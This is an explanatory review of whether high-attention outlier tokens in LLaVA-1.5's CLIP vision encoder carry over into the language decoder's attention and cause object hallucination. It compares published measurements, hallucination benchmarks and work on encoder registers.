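# Do the attention patterns of a vision encoder carry over into the language decoder and shape what a vision-language model says?

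## How an image reaches the words of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and replies in text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the picture. Most of these models combine two transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The language decoder takes those vectors and the user's text and produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

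Both transformers rely on attention, a mechanism that sets how much each token draws on every other. In *DAMRO*, Gong, Ming and colleagues (2024) compared attention in the encoder and decoder of the open model LLaVA-1.5 and reported that both concentrate on the same few patches of background. They attributed the decoder's pattern to the encoder, and they argued that this pattern causes object hallucination, in which a model names objects that are not in the picture. Whether attention can carry over in this way depends first on what the encoder passes to the decoder.

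### One image through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, which is old for the field, but researchers still study it because its weights are public and its design is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from an encoder called CLIP, a small connecting network called the projector, and a chat-tuned language model called Vicuna, which serves as the decoder. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the decoder holds more than 95% of the parameters, according to Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*.

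The picture enters at 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called an image token, and adds one more token, [CLS], which belongs to no patch and gathers a summary of the whole picture. All 577 tokens then pass through 24 layers, each of which revises every vector.

CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and it uses only the [CLS] token to do this, as *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) points out. LLaVA instead discards [CLS] and keeps the 576 patch vectors. The code of vLLM, a program for running such models, reflects this step by subtracting one from the encoder's token count.

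The vectors also come from the encoder's next-to-last layer by default, according to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation, a choice that goes back to the first LLaVA. In the paper on that model, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried both layers on a set of multiple-choice science questions and got 90.92% with the next-to-last layer and 89.96% with the last. They guessed that the last layer emphasizes global, abstract properties of the image, while the layer before it keeps more local detail. A one-point gap on one benchmark is weak evidence, but the choice of layer matters for the argument about attention below.

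The projector, a two-layer network, then expands each vector to the decoder's input width. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, it turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. It processes each vector separately and keeps the order, so patch 200 becomes image token 200. Neo and colleagues note that the projected vectors have no readable meaning in the decoder's vocabulary at this point, so a photo of a car does not yield something close to the decoder's vector for the word "car".

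The decoder then receives a single sequence made up of a system message, the 576 image tokens and the user's question (*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). In the 7B model, this sequence passes through 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). After the last layer, the decoder uses only the vector at the last position to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by a vocabulary matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

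The encoder stayed frozen throughout training. The first stage adjusted only the projector, using 558,000 image-text pairs, and the second adjusted the projector and the decoder together, using 665,000 instruction examples. Any unusual behavior in the encoder therefore comes from CLIP's own training, and the decoder could adapt to it during the second stage.

### What attention computes

Both halves use the same formula:

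$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

Each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys are used to match tokens, and values hold the content that moves between them. To update token *i*, the layer takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of every token *j* and divides it by the square root of *d*, the length of a key, so that the scores don't grow with that length. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, called the attention weights of token *i*. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight, sums the results, applies one more learned transformation, and adds the output to *i*'s vector.

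Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the weights can be very uneven. If one image token out of 576 has a score of 8 and the rest have 0, that token gets 84% of the weight, compared with 0.17% under an even split. A token with a large weight can still contribute little, because the weight multiplies the token's value vector, which may be close to zero.

Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. "The attention of layer 20" therefore always means either an average over the heads or the attention of one chosen head.

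The remaining term, *M*, is the mask, which only the decoder uses. In the encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch and to [CLS]. In the decoder, *M* is zero when token *j* is at or before position *i* and minus infinity when it comes later, which forces the weight on later tokens to zero. The image token from the top left corner can therefore attend to no other image token, while the one from the bottom right can attend to all of them.

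The mask also keeps image tokens from drawing on the question, because the question follows the picture in LLaVA-1.5's standard prompt. As Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) explain in *What's in the Image?*, the vectors at the image positions are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and they stay fixed as the reply grows. Only the queries from the text change with the question and the reply.

The order of the image tokens also matters. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) moved the image tokens with unusually large vectors to the front of the image sequence so that all the others could attend to them. They reported better results on several models without retraining, particularly on tasks that require an overall understanding of the image.

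### Two kinds of attention map

An attention map shows the attention weight on each image patch. For the encoder, it usually shows the weights from [CLS] to the 576 patches, arranged on the 24 by 24 grid. For the decoder, it shows the weights from a token of the reply (or from the last token of the prompt, which produces the reply's first word) to the 576 image tokens, arranged on the same grid.

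Gong and colleagues illustrate their claim with two maps of the decoder's attention. When LLaVA-1.5 writes "plant" about a picture that contains a potted plant, the attention lands on the plant. When it writes "clock" although there is no clock, the attention falls mostly on background patches that also stand out in the encoder's map. The paper presents this pair of maps as a chosen example.

Encoder and decoder attention maps are less alike than they look. An encoder map depends only on the image, while a decoder map changes from word to word. The decoder's weights on the image also do not add up to one, because text tokens receive some of the attention. In InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, Kaduri and colleagues found that the words of the prompt made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention. Rescaling a decoder map for display can make a small amount of attention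 to the image look like a lot. Every map also depends on which layer, head and word are chosen, or how they are averaged, so two studies can both compare "the attention maps" of one model on the same photo and measure different things.

To compare the attention maps, Gong and colleagues treat an encoder token and a decoder token as the same when they correspond to the same place in the image. This works in LLaVA-1.5 because the projector passes on exactly one vector per patch, but many other models lack this correspondence. MiniGPT-4 compresses the image into 32 vectors and Qwen-VL-Chat into 256, according to *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026), and an individual MiniGPT-4 vector doesn't represent a particular place. LLaVA-NeXT keeps one vector per patch but encodes up to five views of a picture separately, producing up to 2,880 vectors,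 according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Findings about matching positions in LLaVA-1.5 need to be tested again in each of these designs.

### The weights stay behind

The decoder never receives the encoder's attention weights. The encoder uses them to mix values and then discards them. Only the 576 vectors pass through the projector, in a fixed order, and the decoder then computes its own attention, with its own matrices and with queries that come largely from text. Luo and colleagues find that the decoder favors tokens that stood out in the encoder, but they stress that the correlation is "not architecturally enforced".

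The decoder has no access to the encoder's attention values, so Gong and colleagues cannot be literally right that it focuses on the outlying tokens "due to their high attention value in visual encoder". The claim could still hold indirectly if some property of a patch's vector attracts attention in the encoder, that property (or a trace of it) survives the projector, and the decoder's matrices turn it into a key that scores high against most queries. Any of these steps could fail. The decoder might also concentrate its attention on a few image tokens without any help from the encoder, since language models do much the same with plain text.

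Gong and colleagues describe their encoder map as coming from the final layer, but LLaVA-1.5 by default takes its vectors from the layer before. Weights computed in the final layer therefore cannot affect what the decoder receives. Even in earlier layers, the weights that [CLS] gives to the patches change only the [CLS] vector, which LLaVA discards. They can influence the patch vectors only if patches attend to [CLS] in some later layer. The [CLS] map is probably best read as a symptom of something in the vectors. Any cause of the decoder's behavior in the encoder's output must lie in the vectors' direction, length or order.

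### Counting objects that are not there

To find out whether any of this leads to false descriptions, researchers need a way to count them. They mostly use two tests, both of which usually draw on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labeled objects from 80 categories.

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, checks the objects that a caption mentions against those labels. It gives two numbers:

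$$\text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

For example, one caption mentions a dog, a couch and a clock, but its photo has no clock. A second caption mentions a person and a bicycle, and both are in its photo. One of the two captions contains a false object, so CHAIR_S is 50%. One of the five mentioned objects is false, so CHAIR_I is 20%. If the first caption had also mentioned a vase that wasn't there, CHAIR_I would rise to two in six, or 33%, and CHAIR_S would stay at 50%.

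Lower scores are better on both, which favors models that generate little text. Caption length matters a great deal. Gong and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 12.4% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 when the prompt asks for a short caption, and 60.2% in a separate experiment whose sample outputs run to several sentences.

POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a clock in the image?" The right answer is yes for half of them. For the other half, POPE picks absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that tend to appear alongside the ones in the photo. The third method, called adversarial, produces the hardest questions, because a model that relies on which objects usually appear together will report a fork whenever the photo shows a knife.

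Papers usually report accuracy or F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that it confirms). A model that always answered yes would get 50% accuracy and an F1 of about 67, so scores in the eighties are less impressive than they sound.

POPE scores also vary from paper to paper. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's developers report F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the three versions, while Gong and colleagues measured 82.0, 80.9 and 78.5 for the unmodified model. The developers always took the most probable word, whereas Gong and colleagues sampled at random, which probably explains part of the gap. A three-point gain on POPE is smaller than the difference between these two baselines.

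### Four questions inside one claim

The 2024 claim combines several claims that could be true or false separately. The simplest is that the encoder and the decoder attend most to the same positions in the image. Anyone with access to the weights can measure this, though they must choose which layers, heads and words to use.

Inheritance is a causal claim. The encoder's and decoder's attention maps can agree because the encoder changed certain vectors in a way that draws the decoder's attention, or because the encoder and decoder independently favor blank patches. Measuring the overlap more precisely cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to alter the encoder, or the vectors it outputs, and check whether the decoder's attention pattern changes.

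Heavy attention to a token does not show that the token supplies any information. Heavily attended tokens might hold a summary of the whole scene that the decoder uses, or they might hold almost nothing and absorb weight only because softmax weights must sum to one.

Even if the decoder does draw on these tokens, they would not necessarily make it state falsehoods. A summary of a kitchen could help it name the oven correctly, or could make it more likely to mention a clock that is not on the wall. Hallucinations might also come mostly from language patterns the decoder has learned. Gong and colleagues conclude that the tokens do cause hallucinations, based on a correlation and a decoding method that lowers hallucination scores, and they acknowledge in their limitations that the case is purely empirical.

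## Why vision encoders concentrate attention on a few background patches

An encoder outlier is an image token that receives far more attention in the encoder than most other image tokens. Its vector is usually much longer than those of the tokens around it. Other names for these tokens are ViT sinks (after "Vision Transformer", the usual encoder design), high-norm tokens and massive tokens.

Identifying sinks requires a threshold for "far more" attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives a general rule that a token is a sink if the total attention it receives from all tokens exceeds the average total by some large factor, such as 1,000. No token in LLaVA-1.5's encoder could meet a threshold of 1,000, because the encoder has 577 tokens, which makes the average total 1 and the highest possible total 577. Studies of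 vision encoders therefore use other rules.

### Picking out the outliers

Many researchers go by the norm, which is the length of a token's vector:

$$\lVert x\rVert_2=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2+\dots+x_D^2}$$

Luo and colleagues found that most tokens in a vision-language model's encoder have a norm below 60, while three to five per image exceed 100. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) sets the cutoff for a high norm at 75 in CLIP's last layer. Because the scale of the norms differs between encoders, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SinkPruner*, replace the fixed cutoff with the 1% of tokens that have the largest norms, or six tokens in a 24 by 24 grid.

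Other studies identify these tokens by how much attention they receive from [CLS]. Gong and colleagues take the *k* image tokens that receive the most in the encoder's final layer. They adjust *k* to the encoder because InstructBLIP, another model they tested, has only 256 image tokens. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one middle layer and counts a token if [CLS] attends to it at least as much as [CLS] attends to itself.

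The two criteria, norm and attention, don't always select the same tokens. Li and colleagues found that in the encoders of multimodal models, the tokens with the largest norms consistently rank at the top for [CLS] attention. But Lu and colleagues, who studied CLIP and an encoder called DINOv2, report that some tokens with very large norms fall below their attention threshold. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) shows a patch in the large version of DINOv2 that dominates the attention map although its norm is ordinary.

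Such mismatches are possible because each layer of these encoders normalizes every vector before calculating queries and keys, which removes most of the difference in length. A very long vector attracts attention only if its direction suits the queries, and a vector of ordinary length can have a suitable direction too. The outliers that Gong and colleagues selected by attention and those that Luo and colleagues selected by norm may overlap heavily in CLIP, but this still needs to be checked.

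### The discovery in 2023

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) started by asking why DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels, performed poorly with LOST, a method that locates objects using an encoder's internal vectors. DINOv2 did well on most other tasks, and its predecessor DINO had worked well with LOST. DINOv2's attention maps contained isolated bright spots in the background that were absent from DINO's. Similar spots appeared in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, which learns from labeled images.

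In the largest DINOv2 model, the tokens at these spots had norms roughly ten times those of other tokens. The norms fell into two groups, so Darcet and colleagues set the cutoff at 150 and found 2.37% of tokens above it. The norms of these outliers began to diverge from the rest around layer 15 of 40. The outliers emerged only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

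The outliers mostly sat on patches that looked almost the same as their four neighbors, such as plain background. They were also more common near the edges of the picture, probably because people tend to put their subject in the middle. In the released version of DINOv2, the outliers' positions also formed vertical stripes across many images. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to how the training code resized the position information, and the stripes vanished when they corrected the resizing.

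Linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict some fact from a single vector, recovered less information about a patch's position and pixels from outliers than from ordinary tokens. They picked the correct grid position for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. The error in reconstructing the patch's pixels was 25.2 for outliers and 18.4 for ordinary tokens.

The probe classified whole images more accurately from one outlier token than from an ordinary one. On a set of aircraft photos, accuracy was 17.1% from an ordinary patch and 79.1% from an outlier, not far below the 87.3% from [CLS]. The advantage was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, where accuracy was 69.0% from an outlier and 65.8% from an ordinary patch. A probe can show that a vector contains some information, but not whether later layers use it.

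### Registers as a place for the outliers to go

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained encoders learn to recognize patches that repeat what their neighbors contain, and reuse them to hold information about the whole image during processing. For example, an encoder loses little by overwriting a patch in the middle of a blue sky, because the surrounding patches contain the same information.

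If an encoder uses background patches for storage, it should stop doing so when given separate storage. "Vision Transformers Need Registers" tested this by adding registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, start from learned values and are discarded at the output. When DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III were trained from scratch with registers, the very large norms disappeared from the patches in all three. In DINOv2, they appeared in the registers instead. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps, but most experiments used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

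The registers took over the outliers' information as well as their norms. On the aircraft photos, a probe reached 71.1% accuracy using a register, compared with 73.3% using the outliers of a model without registers. The ordinary patches barely changed.

The effect of registers depended on the encoder. With registers, LOST's score on one set of photos rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 but fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1. Darcet and colleagues saw that OpenCLIP's outliers stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values, so these outliers may contribute little despite their large attention weights. This observation is based on a few example images, but LLaVA-1.5 uses an encoder from the same family.

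### A handful of neurons sets the location

Training with registers removes outliers but doesn't show how an encoder makes them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced that process in a small version of OpenCLIP and found a similar one in DINOv2.

Each encoder layer mixes tokens through attention, then sends each token separately through a small network called an MLP. Each of the MLP's inner units, or neurons, has a fixed output vector, and the neuron's activation sets how much of that vector the MLP adds to the token. Jiang and colleagues recorded the largest patch norm after each attention step and each MLP across 1,000 images. In OpenCLIP, this norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and strong attention from [CLS] followed.

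Jiang and colleagues then compared the neurons' activations at the most extreme outlier with those at a random patch. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer had consistently high activations at the outlier, and the same neurons were active at the other outliers in the image. They call these register neurons. To find them automatically, they average each neuron's activation over all outlier positions in a set of images and keep the neurons with the highest averages, ten for OpenCLIP.

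To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, they changed the neurons' activations while the encoder was running. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation in the image to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier then formed at the chosen patch, which took on the large norm and the attention from [CLS]. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Changing randomly chosen neurons did not have this effect, even when the register neurons' high activations were copied into them.

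The same technique gives causal evidence that outliers lose local detail. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has another object's name written on it. These attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% once Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the writing. Blanking out the text in the image lowered the rate to 7.6%.

Jiang and colleagues append a vector of zeros, called a test-time register, to the image tokens and move the register neurons' activations there, with no retraining. This removes the outliers from the patches and the bright background spots from the [CLS] attention map. OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. DINOv2's LOST score rose from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers, while OpenCLIP's barely changed. The method also works on the encoder inside a vision-language model, so researchers can use it to test directly whether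 the decoder inherits the encoder's attention patterns.

These experiments show where in the network outliers come from, but they don't explain why training produces register neurons. Jiang and colleagues also note that they looked only at neurons, and that attention layers or position information may contribute.

### Storage, or somewhere to put attention

The encoder depends on its outliers. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head an extra key and value, both averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%.

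This result fits poorly with the storage hypothesis, because the extra key and value are the same for every picture and so cannot store anything about a particular one. For this encoder and this task, the later layers seem to need somewhere to put attention, and the contents of that place seem to matter little. The survey by Su and colleagues describes a common explanation of this kind. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head still has to put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant, and putting it on a token with little content of its own does the least harm.

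Lu and colleagues found something similar in CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder used in LLaVA-1.5. This encoder normally produces two or three of these massive tokens per image. When they masked those tokens, other patches developed large norms in their place, in a roughly fixed order. This would plausibly happen if the encoder needs somewhere to put attention, though it might also happen if the encoder needs storage.

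Their layer-by-layer maps show that the outliers attend strongly to [CLS] and to themselves in layers 9 and 10, and that all tokens attend strongly to the outliers from layer 11. The outliers therefore form well before the next-to-last of the 24 layers, where LLaVA takes its patch vectors. Because the outliers attend to [CLS], the summary information in that token can also enter the patch vectors, even though LLaVA discards [CLS] itself.

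Outliers can reveal what a picture shows even though their vectors are extremely similar to one another. Li and colleagues found this similarity, and *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that it is high even between different images. According to *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work linked the outliers' shared direction to the one that a layer's weights amplify most, which would make it a property of the network rather than the picture. Each outlier probably combines a large common part with small differences that depend on the image. The common part would dominate a similarity score, but a linear probe could still pick up the differences.

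Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, see large norms as a late symptom of a wider problem. The labels or captions used in training describe only the image as a whole, and most of an image is usually background. They argue that the encoder takes a shortcut by spreading information about the main object into the many background patches. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) proposes a related explanation.

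To measure this, Shi and colleagues found the patch most similar to [CLS] in each image and checked whether it lay on the labeled object. It did in 39.8% of images for OpenCLIP and 37.6% for OpenCLIP with registers, so removing the large norms did not help. An older kind of network without attention between patches scored 53.9% when trained the same way as OpenCLIP. In an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, the score was low from the start of training, long before Darcet and colleagues saw large norms in DINOv2. Restricting attention to small windows of nearby patches in every layer of a small encoder raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

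However, their score measures similarity to [CLS], and a patch can be similar to [CLS] without having a large norm or receiving much attention. Shi and colleagues make a good case that a background bias remains even with registers, but they show less about why a few particular patches become outliers.

### Which encoders have outliers

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiments on a wider range of encoders. They confirmed the main results for the giant version of DINOv2, but found that model size explains less than it had seemed to. The small and base versions of DINOv2 had no visible outliers, and neither did the original DINO. However, small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them, and the base version of OpenCLIP had larger norms than the much bigger "huge" version.

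They also tested two hierarchical encoders, Swin and PVT, which don't process the image as one uniform grid with unrestricted attention. For each encoder, they trained probes on ordinary tokens and on the 2% of tokens with the largest norms:

| Encoder | Large-norm tokens | Image class, ordinary / top 2% | Grid position, ordinary / top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | Clear outliers | 50.0% / 68.3% | 45.5% / 7.6% |
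| OpenCLIP, base | Clear outliers | 59.2% / 69.5% | 6.8% / 8.2% |
| DeiT-III, medium | Clear outliers | 69.2% / 79.0% | 7.5% / 7.1% |
| DINOv2, small | No visible outliers | 55.6% / 57.0% | 28.1% / 19.2% |
| Swin, small | Clusters on coherent regions | 74.1% / 76.2% | 19.4% / 13.4% |
| PVT, b2 | Clear outliers | 69.3% / 63.5% | 37.8% / 100% |

In the three standard encoders with clear outliers, the outlier tokens are much better than ordinary ones for classifying the image. The evidence on local information is less consistent. In OpenCLIP, position predictions from outliers were exactly right slightly more often than those from ordinary tokens but were further off on average, and pixel reconstructions from outliers were much worse. PVT reverses the pattern found in DINOv2, since its outliers are worse than ordinary tokens for classification but give perfect position predictions.

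The 2% threshold affects these comparisons because it labels some tokens as outliers in every encoder. In the small DINOv2, it selects tokens that are only a little longer than the rest. These tokens have almost no advantage in classification but still do worse on position. Worse position scores therefore don't by themselves show that an encoder has outliers. PVT's final grid has only 49 tokens, so the threshold selects about one per image, and a probe could score 100% simply because the longest vector always falls in the same place. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the same threshold would select about 12 of the 576 image tokens, but Luo and colleagues found only three to five with norms above 100.

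A bright spot in an encoder's attention map does not necessarily mark an important object. It may be a piece of wall that the encoder uses for something else. Li and colleagues point out that several methods for speeding up vision-language models keep the image tokens with the most [CLS] attention, and so retain near-identical outliers while dropping more informative patches. When Jiang and colleagues used OpenCLIP's attention map to outline objects, adding a test-time register raised the average overlap with the true outline from 34.7% to 40.0%, although the share of correctly labeled pixels fell slightly.

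Results from CLIP may not carry over to the encoders in newer vision-language models either. Many of these use SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, learns from images and text. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that SigLIP2's outliers were substantially more severe than DINOv2's. Test-time registers sometimes had to be applied more than once, because a second set of outliers could appear after the first was removed.

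## How closely the two attention maps agree

Published results on LLaVA-1.5 range from strong overlap between encoder and decoder attention to little decoder attention on the encoder's outliers. Some of this variation may arise because the studies chose different layers, words and ranking methods. The measured overlap also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, because two unrelated maps of 576 patches will sometimes share a top patch.

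### Measures and chance levels

Gong and colleagues compare the two maps with an overlap rate:

$$H_i=\frac{|S_v(i)\cap S_l(i)|}{i}$$

Here $S_v(i)$ is the set of the *i* image tokens that receive the most attention in the encoder, $S_l(i)$ is the corresponding set for the decoder, and the bars count the tokens in a set. If the encoder's top three are patches 40, 41 and 300 and the decoder's are patches 12, 300 and 575, they share one patch, so $H_3$ is 1/3. The order within each top three and the size of the weights don't affect $H_3$.

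Their other measure, *F*, is the share of the decoder's image attention that lands on the encoder's top three tokens:

$$F=\frac{a(L_v(1))+a(L_v(2))+a(L_v(3))}{\sum_{k=1}^{576}a(k)}$$

In this formula, $a(k)$ is the decoder's attention to image token *k*, and $L_v(j)$ is the position of the token that ranks *j*-th in the encoder. The denominator leaves out text tokens, so *F* describes how the decoder divides its image attention among the image tokens. One token that receives a lot of attention can produce the same *F* as three that each receive a moderate amount.

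Luo and colleagues group the image tokens by the norm of their vectors in the encoder and average the decoder's attention within each group. They do not use the encoder's attention weights.

If the decoder's top *i* tokens were drawn at random from all 576, each of the encoder's top *i* tokens would have an *i*/576 chance of being among them, so the expected value of $H_i$ would also be *i*/576. That is 0.17% for the top token, 0.52% for the top three and 1.7% for the top ten. The chance of at least one match among the top ten would be about 16%, so a single shared token in one image is weak evidence that the maps agree. An average of one shared token in ten over many images would be about six times the chance level. For *F*, perfectly even attention would give any three tokens 3/576 of the total, or 0.52%.

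This baseline is probably too lenient. Encoder outliers are more common near the edges of a picture, as Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2, and the decoder attends more to the lower part of the picture in some layers. These tendencies could push the overlap above *i*/576 even if the two maps came from different photos. A stricter test would measure the overlap between the encoder's map of one image and the decoder's map of another, and count only how far the same-image overlap exceeds it. Gong and colleagues give neither baseline alongside their results.

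### Evidence that the maps overlap

Gong and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from COCO and asked LLaVA-1.5, "What can you see in this image?" They then calculated both measures, once for whole captions and once for the words that name objects. They plotted $H_i$ for *i* from 1 to 10 and described the outliers in the two maps as highly consistent.

*F* was between 5.4% and 6.1%, with only small differences between true and false descriptions. This is roughly 2% for each of the encoder's top three tokens, and 10 to 12 times what they would get if attention were spread evenly. The other tokens together received about 94% of the decoder's image attention, so the paper's remark that the outliers "get most of the attention compared to other tokens" is true only when comparing individual tokens.

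The encoder's map looks much more concentrated. Gong and colleagues report that its top three tokens receive more than 99% of the attention. If so, the two maps would share little weight even when they rank the same patches first. The weight two maps share at a patch is the smaller of their two weights there. The shared weight can total at most *F*, about 6%, over the top three patches, and at most the encoder's remaining 1% over the other 573. The maps would therefore share at most about 7% of their weight.

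The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with other work. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the top 20% of image tokens, about 115 of the 576, receive around 80% of the [CLS] attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two figures cannot describe the same quantity, because the top 115 tokens include the top three. Zhang and colleagues averaged over attention heads and used a different set of images. Gong and colleagues used the final layer, and a different treatment of heads might explain much of the gap. By either measurement, the encoder's attention is more concentrated than the decoder's.

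Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the decoder using token norms. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they measured the attention from the answer's words to the image tokens, averaged over 1,000 image-question pairs. The three to five tokens per image with a norm above 100 each received 1.13% of the attention, about seven times the 0.153% that each ordinary token received. In a separate analysis of 300 pairs, groups of tokens with higher norms received more of the decoder's attention.

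The two studies roughly agree on how much attention a few image tokens receive, if both measure it as a share of the attention to the whole image. Luo and colleagues don't say that they do, but they appear to, because some 570 ordinary tokens at 0.153% each add up to 87%. Three to five outliers at 1.13% each would then receive 3.4% to 5.7% in total, compared with 5.4% to 6.1% for the three tokens that Gong and colleagues selected by attention.

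Luo and colleagues also found decoder sinks that are not encoder outliers, and these received slightly more attention, 1.27% each. If all the image weights add up to 100%, their averages imply about seven such sinks per image, alongside about four encoder outliers. The decoder's top ten would then typically contain three or four of the encoder's outliers, for an $H_{10}$ of 30% to 40%. This is only a rough estimate from averages, but it would put the overlap far above chance, even though more than half of the decoder's top tokens would not be encoder outliers.

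They repeated the measurement on three other models. Two of them use SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, and InternVL2.5 uses its own encoder, InternViT.

| Model | Encoder | Norm cutoff | Attention per encoder outlier | Attention per decoder sink | Attention per ordinary token | Outlier compared with ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | 100 | 1.13% | 1.27% | 0.15% | 7 times |
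| TinyLLaVA-0.5B | SigLIP | 120 | 0.72% | 1.81% | 0.13% | 6 times |
| TinyLLaVA-3B | SigLIP | 120 | 3.29% | 3.67% | 0.11% | 30 times |
| InternVL2.5-4B | InternViT | 35 | 1.17% | 0.54% | 0.34% | 3 times |

Encoder outliers received more attention than ordinary tokens in all four models, but the strength of the effect varied about ninefold. The accompanying text gives a range of 3 to 10 times, which doesn't fit the figures for TinyLLaVA-3B. In the smallest model, the decoder's own sinks received more than twice as much attention as the encoder's outliers. In InternVL2.5, the encoder's outliers received more attention than the decoder's sinks.

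*Nüwa* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making vision-language models faster, reports the highest overlap. It compares the three tokens with the largest norms in LLaVA-1.5-7B to the three that the decoder weighted most. The overlap was 72% when the model answered questions about an image and 66% when it located an object from a description (grounding), compared with 0.52% expected by chance.

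However, Huang and colleagues used gradient-weighted attention, which combines each attention weight with its gradient. The gradient measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the model's prediction, so a token with a large attention weight can still rank low if the prediction barely depends on it. Gradient weighting might therefore remove some of the decoder's own sinks from the top three, moving the encoder's outliers up into their place. That would explain why the overlap is higher than we would expect from Luo and colleagues' averages.

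It is also unclear which norm they used. The appendix refers to the norm of a token, but the method uses the norm of a token's key vector in the encoder, and the two norms may select different tokens. They also don't report the number of images or the range of decoder layers behind the two percentages. The percentages are good evidence that large-norm tokens matter to the decoder's calculation, but they are not values of $H_3$ as Gong and colleagues define it.

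### Evidence that the decoder disregards the outliers

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reaches the opposite conclusion for CLIP-based models such as LLaVA-1.5. It reports that high-norm CLIP tokens do not receive high attention in the language model, which "largely disregards" them. It treats the decoder's sinks as a separate group of image tokens that arises within the language model.

This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that the decoder has separate sinks of its own. The two studies disagree about the encoder's outliers, which should receive about seven times as much attention as an ordinary token according to Luo and colleagues, but little attention according to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* The latter paper gives no average attention weight to compare with 1.13%, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain.

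A difference in cutoffs is an unlikely explanation. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* counts norms above 75 as high, and Luo and colleagues count norms above 100. Luo and colleagues describe a sharp drop in norms in CLIP-based models, for example from 177.7 to 47.5, so few tokens should lie between the two cutoffs. They also trained versions of their own model with cutoffs from 80 to 120, and its scores on a general benchmark changed by less than 0.2%. That experiment did not measure attention or test a cutoff as low as 75.

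The encoder layer could matter more. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* measures norms in CLIP's last layer, but LLaVA-1.5 passes on vectors from the second-to-last layer. Luo and colleagues suspect that outliers are weaker in an encoder's last layer, because InternVL2.5 takes its vectors from there and showed much weaker signals than the other models. But InternVL2.5 also has a different encoder and decoder, so this comparison can't isolate the layer's effect. In CLIP, Lu and colleagues found that all tokens attend strongly to the outliers from layer 11 of 24 onward. The same positions probably stand out in both of the last two layers, which would limit how much the choice of layer can explain.

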